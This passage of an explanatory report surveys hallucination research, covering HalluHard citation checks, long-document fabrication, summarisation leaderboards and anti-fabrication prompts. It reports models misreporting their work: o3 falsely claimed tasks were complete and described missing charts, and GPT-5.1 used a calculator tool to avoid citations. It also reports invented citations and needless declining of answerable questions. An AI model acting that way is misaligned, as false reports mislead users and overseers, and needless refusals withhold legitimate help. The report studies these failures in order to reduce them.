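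This result seems to conflict with that of Fan and colleagues, who found that models often declined to answer questions about fictitious artworks and papers. The two studies used different models and different kinds of requests. Asking what a paper found invites the model to check whether it has any information about that paper, whereas asking for code that uses a package assumes the package exists.

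Here too, the model sometimes recognised the problem but wrote the code anyway. In about 19% of the bad replies, it first warned that the package might not exist or that the task might be impossible. Another 66% contained no warning. These shares are approximate, because the judge and the human labels agreed on the type of bad reply only 67% of the time.

Long reasoning sometimes led to no answer. MiniMax-M3 used up its limit of 16,384 tokens on 28 of the 361 requests, including eight solvable ones. With a limit of 131,072 tokens, it finished 23 of the 28.

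### How the request is phrased

Dasu and colleagues also placed each request in one of ten framings, such as a question from a learner or a task for internal documentation. None of the framings includes a warning against inventing things.

| Framing | Number of requests | Replies with invented or false content |
|---|---|---|
| "For our internal docs, write a short example" | 23 | 64% |
| "We're modernizing a service and need to" | 26 | 63% |
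| "My tech lead asked me to" | 29 | 56% |
| "I'm on a deadline and need to" | 24 | 52% |
| "Quick question, how do I" | 30 | 44% |
| "I'm learning [the language] and want to" | 32 | 43% |

Rates were highest for framings that present the work as routine and lowest for casual questions and learners' questions. The documentation framing had a rate 21 percentage points higher than the two question framings, with a 95% interval of 8 to 34. Framings that mention a deadline or instructions from a superior fell in between, so pressure on the user does not seem to be the main factor. Dasu and colleagues suggest that models comply more readily when a task sounds already approved.

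Each request appeared in only one framing, so these figures compare different requests as well as different wordings. The groups are small, and some requests are much harder to handle than others. Of the 270 requests, 33 misled at least 16 models and ten misled none. A program assigned the framings pseudo-randomly, and the ranking of the framings stayed the same after Dasu and colleagues adjusted for the type of request. Wording therefore probably has an effect, but the size of that effect is uncertain. Testing every request in all ten framings, as Akimitsu tested each economics problem in all four versions, would give a much better estimate.

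### Missing images and broken tools

An input can also be missing because a file did not load or a search failed. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes tests of such cases. In one of them, OpenAI took questions about charts and removed all the images. A reply that describes the missing chart is a fabrication. The tests compare the reasoning model o3 with its successor, gpt-5-thinking:

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
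|---|---|---|
| Chart questions without the charts | 87% | 9% |
| Web research with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Coding tasks, including ones with insurmountable obstacles | 47% | 17% |
| AbstentionBench questions on which the model should have abstained but did not | 56% | 47% |

The first three rows show the share of replies that OpenAI classed as deceptive, meaning that they misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. The last row is 100 minus OpenAI's reported abstention recall. OpenAI also reports that o3's replies sometimes described tasks as complete when o3 had not done them.

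OpenAI changed what it rewarded when it trained gpt-5-thinking. It gave the model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. These included coding tasks without the network access they needed, research tasks with disabled tools, and requests with important content removed.

The first three tests closely resemble this training and show by far the largest improvements. On AbstentionBench, which covers a much wider range of questions, the failure rate fell by only nine points. The training seems to have worked well in the situations it covered but carried over only partly to others. OpenAI does not report results for a version of GPT-5 without this training, so other differences between the two models may explain some of the improvement.

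In its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI repeats its tests for deceptive behaviour and adds two problems it had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking. These were asking users for unnecessary confirmation and using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations.

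## Long answers with citations and questions about long documents

A long answer may contain dozens of claims, and a model can invent one and get the next right. Readers can check these claims only against a source, which either the model cites or the user supplies. In experiments with both kinds of source, access to sources reduced hallucination, but how much varied widely with the model and the length of the material.

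### How HalluHard checks citations

HalluHard, the benchmark that Fan and colleagues published in February 2026, has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research and medicine, and 200 on programming. The research questions come from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of these papers have 5 to 30 citations, and half have more than 1,000. A typical programming question is a request for five Scala libraries that implement a particular method of keeping a cluster of servers synchronized.

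A second model plays the user and writes follow-up questions based on the conversation so far, for three rounds in total. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources. In the legal version, each sentence that relies on an authority or an outside fact must end with a citation, including the exact page. A model without web search has to produce volume numbers, years and page numbers from memory, and the instruction does not cover what to do if it cannot recall a source. This may encourage the model to invent these details.

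For law, research and medicine, the judge works through these steps:

- It extracts individual claims that have a citation attached, leaving out expressions of uncertainty.
- It searches the web for the cited source in up to five rounds, and opens full web pages and PDFs.
- It selects up to about 1,500 words of relevant text.
- It decides whether the source exists as cited, and whether it fully supports the claim.

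A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. The judge ignores hedged statements and claims without a citation, so a model can lower its hallucination rate by hedging doubtful claims, but also by leaving them uncited.

The table shows the percentage of claims that were hallucinated for some of the models. For coding, it instead shows the percentage of responses with at least one invented package, installation command or function.

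| Model | Average | Coding | Law | Medicine | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1 | 71.0 | 77.3 | 95.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9 | 31.7 | 46.0 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 25.7 | 44.8 | 85.6 | 84.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2 | 29.0 | 33.0 | 29.2 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8 | 36.8 | 46.4 | 72.7 | 79.4 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8 | 32.2 | 33.5 | 74.0 | 75.3 |
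| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 38.2 | 15.8 | 35.6 | 48.8 | 52.6 |

The average mixes two units, since coding is scored per response and research per cited claim. Claude Opus 4.5 with search scores close to 30% in all four fields. In coding, this means that about 71 of every 100 responses were free of the three kinds of invention. In research, a response with five cited claims would have no unsupported ones only about 17% of the time (0.704⁵) if failures were independent. Failures probably cluster in some responses, which would raise that figure, but the research result is still much worse than the coding result.

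These rates are far higher than those on older tests of long answers. Fan and colleagues note that the GPT-5 family can reach a hallucination rate of around 1% on LongFact, even without web access, whereas GPT-5 without reasoning averages 71.8% on HalluHard. LongFact's questions are about topics that the web covers thoroughly, and answers are usually graded using search snippets. HalluHard's questions are about obscure material and require precise citations, and answers are checked against the sources themselves. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of harder questions from that of stricter grading.

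### Sources that do not exist and sources that do not support the claim

The judge's first check fails a reference for a wrong year, volume or page range, even if the source is real and easy to find. The judge rejected one citation of a physics article because the model gave the pages as 637–644 and the publisher's record showed 637–645, but human annotators accepted it. The reference failure rate is therefore an upper estimate of how often a model invents a source outright.

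The second check fails any claim that its source supports only in part. One response said that a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck recommends that teachers ask guiding questions instead of solving a problem for the student, and added sample questions for a physics class. The book covers the general idea but not the physics questions, so the judge failed the claim. Another automatic judge and the human annotators passed it. Many unsupported claims may be plausible extensions of what a source contains, and some may be true.

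The judge can also be too lenient. It accepted a model's claim that the court in a trademark case about the product name "Fish-Fri" had stated a general rule about puns, but a human annotator found no such rule in the opinion. The case existed and was about roughly the right subject, so a reader who only confirmed the citation would have missed the problem.

Fan and colleagues compared the judge with two human annotators on about 120 research claims. It matched their agreed verdicts 97.0% of the time on references and 87.9% of the time on content. On 100 legal claims, it matched a human annotator 94% of the time on references and 86% on content. These are good results for difficult judgments, but the judge disagreed with the annotators on about one content verdict in eight, so the exact levels in the table are less reliable than the large differences between models.

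### What web search changed

On the research questions, search cut the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims with faulty references from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share with content failures from 83.9% to 29.5%. The two rates overlap, because the judge's instructions require it to fail the content whenever it fails the reference. Subtracting the reference failures from all hallucinated claims leaves those in which the reference was sound but did not support what the model wrote:

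| Research questions | Faulty reference | Sound reference, unsupported claim | All hallucinated claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |

With search, both models nearly always cited real sources correctly. For GPT-5.2, however, almost all of the reduction in hallucination came from better references, and the share of its claims that misdescribed a correctly cited source barely changed.

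That comparison slightly understates how much search helped GPT-5.2, because the model also cited many more sources correctly with search and so had more chances to misdescribe them. Among claims with a sound reference, the unsupported share fell from 66% to 49%. For Opus, it fell from 74% to 24%, so search helped Opus much more by either measure.

The difference may come partly from what the models cited. Fan and colleagues report that Claude cited more encyclopaedic sources and GPT more research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the judge could open but the models could not open from the links they retrieved. A model that cannot open a PDF may find the paper's title and abstract, then fill in the methods or results from memory. If so, a search tool that opens PDFs could help GPT-5.2 considerably.

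Search reduced hallucination in some cases but not others. GPT-5.2's rate on coding fell by about half, from 32.2% without search to 15.8% with it. But Opus's rate on coding was 25.7% without search and 29.0% with it, and GPT-5.2's rate on law was 33.5% without search and 35.6% with it. Both increases are small enough to be chance, but the results rule out a large benefit in those two cases.

The same remedy works far better for short questions. Fan and colleagues cite an accuracy of 95.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning and search on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, about 3% of which are faulty. Finding one date on a page is easier than reading a paper and describing it accurately in several sentences.

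### Reasoning effort and longer answers

Fan and colleagues also varied how much reasoning two models did on the legal questions, without search:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucinated claims | Claims checked | Different sources cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | none | 46.4% | 1,267 | 647 |
| GPT-5.2 | low | 28.8% | 1,449 | 798 |
| GPT-5.2 | medium | 33.5% | 1,472 | 882 |
| GPT-5.2 | high | 25.7% | 1,477 | 920 |
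| Claude Opus 4.5 | low | 46.2% | 1,184 | 734 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | medium | 44.7% | 1,389 | 895 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | high | 44.8% | 1,454 | 1,073 |

Switching reasoning on made a large difference to GPT-5.2's hallucination rate, but further effort had no consistent effect. Opus's rate was practically the same at every effort setting. However, Opus cited more sources and made more claims with more effort, so the number of hallucinated claims among those checked rose from about 547 at low effort to about 651 at high effort. The judge checked at most five claims per response, so the number in the full answers may have risen by more.

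The benefit also varied by field and model. Reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's rate by 13 points in law and raised it by one point in medicine. DeepSeek's reasoning model averaged 76.8%, against 75.8% for the version without reasoning. In Python, the programming language in which most models invented the least, reasoning was associated with higher rates in all three pairs of models that can be compared. GPT-5's rate rose from 28.7% to 34.7%, GPT-5.2's from 22.7% to 30.0% and DeepSeek's from 48.7% to 59.7%. Each figure comes from about 150 responses, so any one of these increases could be partly chance, but all three go in the same direction.

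Using a larger or newer model reduced hallucination more dependably. The average hallucination rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for GPT-5, and was lower still for GPT-5.2. Among Anthropic's models, it fell from 79.5% for Haiku 4.5 to 65.6% for Sonnet 4.5 and 60.0% for Opus 4.5. Haiku's low guess rate on AA-Omniscience did not translate into a low hallucination rate on HalluHard, probably because it came from declining most questions, and HalluHard requires a full, cited explanation, which leaves much less room to decline.

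### Why later turns differ between fields

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose over the three rounds of a conversation. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes, the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in repeated addition. As evidence, they counted how many incorrect references from the first round of the research conversations reappeared later:

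| Model | Incorrect references in the first round | Repeated later | Share repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 152 | 19 | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 223 | 21 | 9.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 433 | 16 | 3.7% |

Repetition clearly happens, but for Opus and DeepSeek it involves very few references. An earlier mistake might still do harm in other ways, for example by leading the model to elaborate on a result that a paper never reported.

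Another possible explanation is that later questions ask about finer details, which are harder to answer from memory whatever the model wrote before. The model that plays the user has instructions to be specific, and in law to focus on precedents, cases or principles. Unlike Sinha and colleagues, Fan and colleagues did not test models with a corrected history, so their results are consistent with self-conditioning but not strong evidence for it.

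In coding, the rate fell from turn to turn. Fan and colleagues explain that these conversations start with a broad request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function or handling one special case. A narrower programming task needs fewer unfamiliar packages, and the relevant code is already in the conversation. Narrowing a legal or medical question raises the rate if it calls for a more obscure source. The number of turns may therefore matter less than the knowledge each new turn requires.

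### Rare items and invented ones

A model may write an unsupported claim because it fails to detect that it lacks the knowledge, or because a long answer gives it little opportunity to decline. To examine this, Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions in five subjects. In the questions about artworks and research papers, they used the same templates for rare items and invented ones. The rare items were real works by lesser-known artists and real papers with fewer than 50 citations.

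One question is about the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by Abir Karmakar. Another is about which gallery represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", an invented work by an artist who does not exist. The models were more likely to decline questions about invented works than about real but rare ones, and more likely to give false answers about the real ones.

Fan and colleagues suggest that the training data contains no consistent trace of an invented title but a few traces of a rare one. HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* describes the result as a "dangerous middle zone", in which a question seems answerable and the model fills in missing details with likely ones. As with an obscure botanist's birth date, a few mentions may make a detailed answer probable without making the correct answer clearly more probable than the wrong ones.

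The experiment does not prove that explanation. Models may also recognise invented titles by their style, because the people or programs that make up titles tend to produce typical-sounding ones. If so, models might do worse with fictitious items that look more ordinary. Dasu and colleagues invented npm packages with names much like those of real packages, and models treated most of them as genuine.

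Someone who sees a model decline a question about a made-up name learns little about how it will handle an obscure real case or paper. Confirming that a paper exists is also not enough to verify what a model says about it. One of the rare-item questions asks for a paper's DOI, a string of characters that identifies it online, and a model can invent a DOI for a real paper.

Familiarity had a similar effect in the coding results. DeepSeek's model without reasoning invented something in 48.7% of its Python responses and 82.7% of its responses in Elixir, a much less common language. For Claude Opus 4.5 the figures were 20.0% and 23.3%, so the gap can be small in a stronger model.

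### Questions about documents in the prompt

When the user supplies the documents, the model has to find the answer in them rather than recall it, or establish that they do not contain it. Roig (2026) tested this in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* with 35 open models and more than 172 billion tokens of input and output.

Roig, who works at the company Kamiwaza AI, started with a database of made-up facts and used templates to turn it into documents. Because the database determines what the documents contain, a program can grade every answer without a judge model, and no model can have seen the documents during training. There are three groups of questions:

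- Some ask for a fact from one document.
- Others combine facts from several documents, for instance by counting, adding or comparing them.
- The rest ask about something that is missing, which may be an entity that appears nowhere or an optional detail that a particular document leaves out.

Roig's fabrication rate is the error rate on the last group of questions. Because these questions are unanswerable, it is close to the guess rate. It combines two kinds of error. If the entity appears nowhere in the documents, any specific answer about it is invented. If only a detail is missing, the model may have taken a real value from a neighbouring document, as the research agents studied by Alfaqeeh and colleagues did with numbers from the wrong experiment.

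With documents totalling 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 had the lowest rate of invented answers, at 1.19%. The median across models was about 25%. Both figures use the settings that gave each model its lowest rate, which a user would not know in advance. In other runs, GLM 4.5's rate was as high as 1.88%.

### How much the length of the documents matters

Roig concludes that fabrication rises steeply with length, and that no model stays below 10% at 200,000 tokens. The second statement is correct but easy to misread. Only 11 of the 35 models took the 200,000-token test, and the five with the lowest rates at 32,000 tokens were not among them, because the study excluded models that do not support such long inputs. The fair comparison follows the same models from one length to the next:

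| Fabrication rate at each model's best setting | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.35% | 7.36% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.27% | 10.42% | 46.73% |
| Qwen3 4B (2507 version) | 25.30% | 29.79% | 26.02% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.08% | 38.82% | 43.29% |
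| Median of the 11 models tested at all three lengths | 23.31% | 22.08% | 41.04% |

For those 11 models, the median rate hardly changed between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, then nearly doubled at 200,000. Of the 26 models that took both shorter tests, 19 had a higher rate at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000 and seven had a lower one. The median change was an increase of about four points, which is modest given that results for the same model could differ by more than two points between two servers with identical hardware.

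The increase at 200,000 tokens is much harder to dismiss, but it varied widely between models. Qwen3 Next 80B's rate rose by three points over the whole range, and GLM 4.6's by 62. The two models had the same rate at 32,000 tokens, so a test on short documents would not have predicted this difference.

*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), an earlier and smaller study by Roig with the same method, also found the collapse of GLM 4.6, whose rate rose from 10.2% at 32,000 tokens to 78.6% at 200,000. Other results were less consistent between the two studies. Qwen3 Next 80B had a rate of 40.9% at 32,000 tokens in the earlier study and about 7% in the later one. In the earlier study its rate then fell to 9.6% at 128,000 tokens, although rates usually rise with length. The later study's figures are probably more reliable because it used many more questions,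 but a difference of 34 points for one model is a reason to treat individual rates with caution.

Long inputs also made numerical and comparative work harder. Qwen3 Coder 480B's accuracy fell from 93.1% at 32,000 tokens to 60.7% at 200,000 on questions that combined facts from several documents, but only from 92.9% to 81.7% on questions about a single document. Roig does not count the errors on combined questions as hallucinations, since a wrong total may come from an overlooked document or faulty addition. A user who receives the wrong total cannot tell which of these happened, or whether the model invented a figure.

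### Finding facts and recognising that they are missing

A model that is good at finding information in a document may still be bad at reporting when information is absent. At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 Air answered 91.5% of the single-document questions correctly and Llama 3.1 70B answered 90.2%, but their fabrication rates were 3.4% and 49.5%, respectively. A test limited to facts in the documents would have missed this difference.

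Model size explains little of this. Within the Llama 3.1 family, the fabrication rate was 40.0% for the 8-billion-parameter model, 49.5% for the 70-billion one and 26.5% for the 405-billion one. Roig infers from the differences between families that resistance to fabrication comes from how developers train their models, though the study did not examine that training. The wide range of guess rates on AA-Omniscience is consistent with this inference.

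The two abilities can still fail together. GLM 4.6 answered 57.9% of single-document questions correctly at 200,000 tokens, down from 94.8% at 32,000. A model needs only the right passage to find a fact, but it has to keep track of the whole document to establish that something is absent. Training a model to decline when it finds nothing would therefore help less if it no longer searches the text reliably.

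Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the program picks among probable tokens, did not consistently reduce fabrication, though many developers set it to zero in the hope of getting more factual answers. In Roig's results, a higher temperature gave a lower fabrication rate in 48 of 90 combinations of model, length and hardware, or about half. Fan and colleagues also found almost no effect on HalluHard, where Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 60.0% at temperature 0 and 59.6% at temperature 1. With long documents, a temperature of zero made models more likely to repeat themselves until they reached the output limit. At 200,000 tokens, this happened in 2.59% of GLM 4.7's responses at temperature 0 and in 0.05% at temperature 1.

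Roig tested no proprietary models, and the open ones date from 2025 or earlier. AIMultiple's *AI Hallucination*, published by an industry-analysis site, tested some later models with 204 questions about figures missing from long texts. Claude Fable 5, running as an agent, handled all of them correctly. When the site placed the relevant article in the middle of the text, GPT-5.5 was correct on 100% of the questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 97.1%, Claude Opus 4.8 on 76.5% and GPT-5.4-mini on 33.8%. The test is small, and running one model as an agent makes the comparison uneven, but the results suggest that some 2026 models almost never invent missing figures under favourable conditions, while others from the same year still do so on most of the questions.

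### Summaries that must stay within a passage

Summarising a supplied passage is an easier test, because the model does not have to look for a particular fact or decide whether it is there. Vectara, a software company, publishes a leaderboard for this task and instructs each model to use only the passage. Tamber, Bao and colleagues report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that Vectara has tracked hallucination rates since 2023 with HHEM, a model that detects statements the passage does not support.

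As models improved, their scores on the original passages were all close to the top, and the leaderboard no longer distinguished well between them. Vectara therefore switched to a richer, more demanding set of passages and changed the evaluation method. A model's hallucination rates on the two sets are not comparable, so a higher rate on the new set does not mean the model has become worse. A very low rate on the old set also does not show that a model can summarise a long contract or technical report without adding anything that isn't in it.

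The detector also introduces errors. Tamber and colleagues developed a second way to measure unsupported statements because they had observed limitations in current detection methods.

Fan and colleagues raise a different objection, that tests confining a model to supplied text partly measure whether it follows the instruction to use nothing else. If a passage mentions Marie Curie and the summary adds that she won two Nobel Prizes, the statement is true and the training data supports it, but the model has broken the instruction. That is not a hallucination by the definition used here, although a lawyer who needs a summary of only what a contract says would have good reason to count such an addition as an error.

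## Experiments on prompts that warn against fabrication

AA-Omniscience included its anti-fabrication instruction in every run, and Akimitsu's economics benchmark never used one, so neither shows the effect of such an instruction. Several experiments in medicine, mathematics and citation compare the same models with and without one, and in most of them the instruction reduced invented content. The number of correct answers withheld as a result varied much more, and some of the most striking results do not include that figure.

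### Invented details in clinical cases

In 2025, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested six models on 300 patient cases written by doctors. Each case contained one made-up disease, symptom or test. Examples in HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* are a lab test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". The models first interpreted the cases without guidance, then with a one-line caution. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation*, the caution warned that the information provided might be inaccurate.

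Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025) gives the average rates and those for GPT-4o, the best of the six. If every model counts equally in the average, the rates for the other five follow by subtraction:

| | Without caution | With caution | Fall in points | Fall as share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six models | 66% | 44% | 22 | 33% |
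| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% | 30 | 57% |
| Average of the other five | about 69% | about 48% | about 20 | about 30% |

Eyal Klang, one of the researchers, said that the warning cut errors "nearly in half". That is close to the result for GPT-4o, but the average error rate across the models fell by only a third, and the other five models still accepted the false detail in about half of the cases with the warning. The worst model, a distilled version of DeepSeek, accepted it in more than 80% of cases without the warning. Lowering the temperature made no real difference. Roig found the same in other tasks, as did Fan and colleagues.

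The researchers counted a reply as a hallucination if it endorsed the false detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. In an example from HealthDay, the reply described "Helkand Disease" as "a rare genetic disorder characterized by intestinal malabsorption and diarrhea", a fabrication that neither medicine nor the prompt supports. By contrast, a model that only repeats the made-up name in a list of findings has copied it from the prompt and may have invented nothing. Replies that avoided mentioning the false detail counted as correct, so part of the improvement may come from replies that left it out. Such a reply would not alert a doctor who had mistyped the name of a test.

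The warning reduced the rate far more in a later model, GPT-5. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *New Model, Old Risks?* and found that GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs without a warning and 7.67% with a single mitigation prompt. GPT-5's rate was higher than GPT-4o's without the warning but a third of GPT-4o's with it, so someone who compared the models only without a warning would have chosen the wrong one for use with a warning.

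These results probably show such a caution at its best, because every case contained a false detail. The warning was therefore always true, and it indicated roughly where the model should look. Most real records contain no made-up diseases. Neither Medical Economics nor Mount Sinai reports how often the caution made models question genuine details, which could matter more than the fall in errors. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 records contain a false detail. At GPT-5's rates, the model would accept 65 of these details without the warning and about 8 with it, so the warning would prevent about 57 errors. If it also made the model question something genuine in 2% of the other 9,900 records, it would cause 198 needless queries, more than three for each error prevented. A hospital might accept that, since checking a term takes little time, but it would need to know how often needless queries occur.

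Nordqvist (2026), in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, tested reminders on 20 models and reports that the share of potentially harmful choices fell from 16.6% to 10.1%, with 19 of the models improving. The experiment measured how models responded to prepared clinical instructions, not whether they invented anything, so it supports only the general point that a short reminder can change a model's behaviour.

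### Four kinds of instruction

The clinical caution is about the input. Most anti-fabrication instructions are about the output, and they differ in what they leave the model to do:

- A prohibition or a demand for accuracy names the unwanted behaviour. One prompt that Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, used includes the line "Do not speculate or include information you're unsure about."
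- Permission to abstain adds an acceptable alternative, as the AA-Omniscience prompt and Song and colleagues' training questions did.
- A restriction limits the model to supplied material. A prompt in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) presents a set of candidate papers and adds: "ONLY select from the provided list. Do not add papers not in the list."
- A checking procedure requires an extra step before the answer. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models had to state their confidence and then "Use this confidence to decide whether to answer or ABSTAIN", a sentence that changed almost nothing.

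Many prompts combine several of these elements. *I-CALM* (2026), for example, proposes a prompt that asks the model to state its confidence, describes payoffs for answering and abstaining, and adds norms of humility and truthfulness.

Some kinds of prohibition are also easier to enforce than others. A program can check whether every title in a reply is on the list of permitted papers, but it cannot tell from the text alone whether the model was sure of a statement. A prohibition on unsure statements therefore relies on the model's own estimate of its certainty.

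### Permission to abstain

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment that compared how often models invented citations under several prompts. Giving models permission to abstain lowered the fabrication rate in every group of questions, including one where no correct citation existed and declining was the right response.

The rates combine models trained only to continue text with versions trained further to answer users, so they don't show how much each kind of model gained. The differences between subjects are also hard to interpret, because the researchers did not count a citation as fabricated if they couldn't verify it, and this happened almost a hundred times as often with legal citations as with academic ones. Under a neutral prompt, 17.87% of legal citations counted as fabricated, and law had the lowest rate of any subject under every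 prompt except one that cued the model to cite, but some of the unverifiable citations may also have been invented.

*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) gave models a transcript of a patient's speech that contained no information about pain and asked for a pain score, so any confident score was baseless. Removing the explicit permission to abstain raised fabrication roughly sixfold in the smallest model, Llama-8B. Its rate of confident but baseless scores reached 15.9% under one of the prompts. The other models were not sensitive to these changes in the prompt.

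The same experiment shows that results can depend on a prompt's exact wording. The researchers wrote three versions of each kind of pressure to answer. GPT-5.2's abstention rate dropped to 18% under one version, but not under the other two. Had they tried only the first, they would have described GPT-5.2 as easy to pressure. Testing only one wording of a helpful instruction could just as easily make a model look better than it is, and the GPT-5 result in the clinical test comes from a single mitigation prompt.

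*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) tested models on solvable and unsolvable mathematics problems, using prompts that signaled with increasing strength that a problem might be unsolvable. Fabrication fell steadily as the signals grew stronger, and models seldom declined solvable problems under any of the prompts tested on those problems.

The strongest prompt, however, told the model what made the problem unsolvable. It could not apply to solvable problems, so the experiment could not measure how many correct answers it would have prevented. It also has little practical use, because a user who knew that a condition was missing would add it instead of asking the model to detect the omission. The weaker prompts are closer to what a user could write without knowing the answer.

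### Restriction to supplied sources

Restrictive prompts have produced some of the lowest fabrication rates. *Paper Pilot* (2026), written by the developers of a tool for drafting scientific papers, compared two system prompts while keeping the user's request the same. With one prompt, GPT-5.2 produced 135 distinct citations, of which 34 (25.2%) were fabricated. With the other, a "gated" prompt meant to tie citations to evidence, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini together produced 168 citations and fabricated none.

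Zero out of 168 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. The test was also small, with GPT-5.2 running each of three writing tasks five times with each prompt. The other prompt included a requirement that GPT-5.2 met by fabricating sources, so part of the gain may come from removing that requirement rather than from the gate. Testing a neutral prompt with neither the requirement nor the gate would separate the two effects.

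A program that only checked whether each identifier existed would have caught just seven of the 34 fabricated citations, because the other 27 attached invented authors or dates to a real identifier. One of the 27 credited a 2011 paper to "Kwiatkowska et al.", but the identifier belonged to an unrelated bioinformatics paper.

An instruction against fabrication can also make models too cautious. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested an instruction alone and in combination with a separate mechanism that could block an answer. The instruction alone reduced the hallucination rate to 0% for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but both models then declined 10% of the answerable items. At that rate, a model given 950 answerable questions and 50 unanswerable ones would decline 95 answerable questions to prevent at most 50 fabricated answers. The older GPT-3.5-turbo still hallucinated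 on 6% of items with the instruction alone and on 4% with the combination.

The researchers then gave the models 100 questions without any supporting text and counted abstention as the only correct reply. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained every time, and GPT-3.5-turbo did so 62% of the time. These figures measure only how well the models followed instructions, since the two GPT-4o models could surely have answered some of the questions correctly.

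In some settings, an instruction against fabrication has nothing to improve. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports no invented answers in 5,760 replies from five models to questions about facts that the supplied text never stated. On questions with a false premise, the share of replies that agreed with the premise was at most 8.3% for any combination of model, format and length. Roig's median fabrication rate on long documents was much higher, at about 25%. The difference probably comes from the models and from how easy it was to notice that something was missing. To tell whether a warning is responsible for a low fabrication rate, a developer therefore needs to measure the rate without the warning first.

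The models in that test did, however, refuse the false-premise questions much more often as the text approached the maximum length each could handle. Refusing is better than accepting a false premise, but correcting it helps the user more.

### Truthfulness prompts when the model knows the answer

Simhi and colleagues tested whether a warning works when the model already has the right answer. They used three small models, Mistral-7B-v0.3, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and short factual questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Before each question, they showed the model three sample questions with answers. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers counted a fact as known if all six answers were correct. About 66% of the TriviaQA questions and 31% of the Natural Questions met this standard.

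The researchers then asked the known questions again under ten prompts that demanded truthfulness. Llama had consistently named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal. After the instruction "Create responses that are truthful and meticulously accurate", it answered "Arctic fox". Overall, 4% to 12% of the answers to known questions were wrong under these prompts.

The experiment doesn't establish that demanding the truth caused the errors, because the truthfulness prompts also contained only one sample question instead of three. In addition, the researchers kept only questions with six correct answers out of six, so a new prompt could worsen the results but not improve them. It might also have corrected some answers that had been wrong before, but those questions were no longer in the test.

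A fairer comparison uses another prompt from the same experiment that also had one sample question. It describes two students, Alice and Bob, who only need to pass a test, and adds that guessing is better than leaving a question blank. It also contains deliberate typing errors. The table shows the share of known questions that each model got wrong:

| Model | TriviaQA, truthfulness prompts | TriviaQA, Alice and Bob | Natural Questions, truthfulness prompts | Natural Questions, Alice and Bob |
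|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.0% | 4.2% | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.3% | 6.2% | 11.9% | 13.9% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.9% | 6.4% | 9.7% | 12.3% |

Every model did better when the prompt demanded the truth than when it encouraged guessing, but always by less than three percentage points. Demanding accuracy did little to help these models use the knowledge they had.

The experiment could not have detected a benefit from abstention, because Simhi and colleagues counted any answer that differed from the reference as a hallucination, and "I don't know" would have counted as one. In a manual check of 40 answers marked wrong, only one was essentially correct, so strict marking of alternative spellings or wordings does not explain the results.

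They also tested prompts, including a self-reflection prompt, as a remedy for errors that models made with high certainty despite knowing the answer. Under ordinary-sounding prompts, such errors made up 9% to 43% of the wrong answers to questions whose answers the model knew, depending on the model and the measure of certainty. Prompts did worse on these errors than methods based on the model's uncertainty, and both did worse than small classifiers that use the model's internal activity.

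### Instructions that push models to answer

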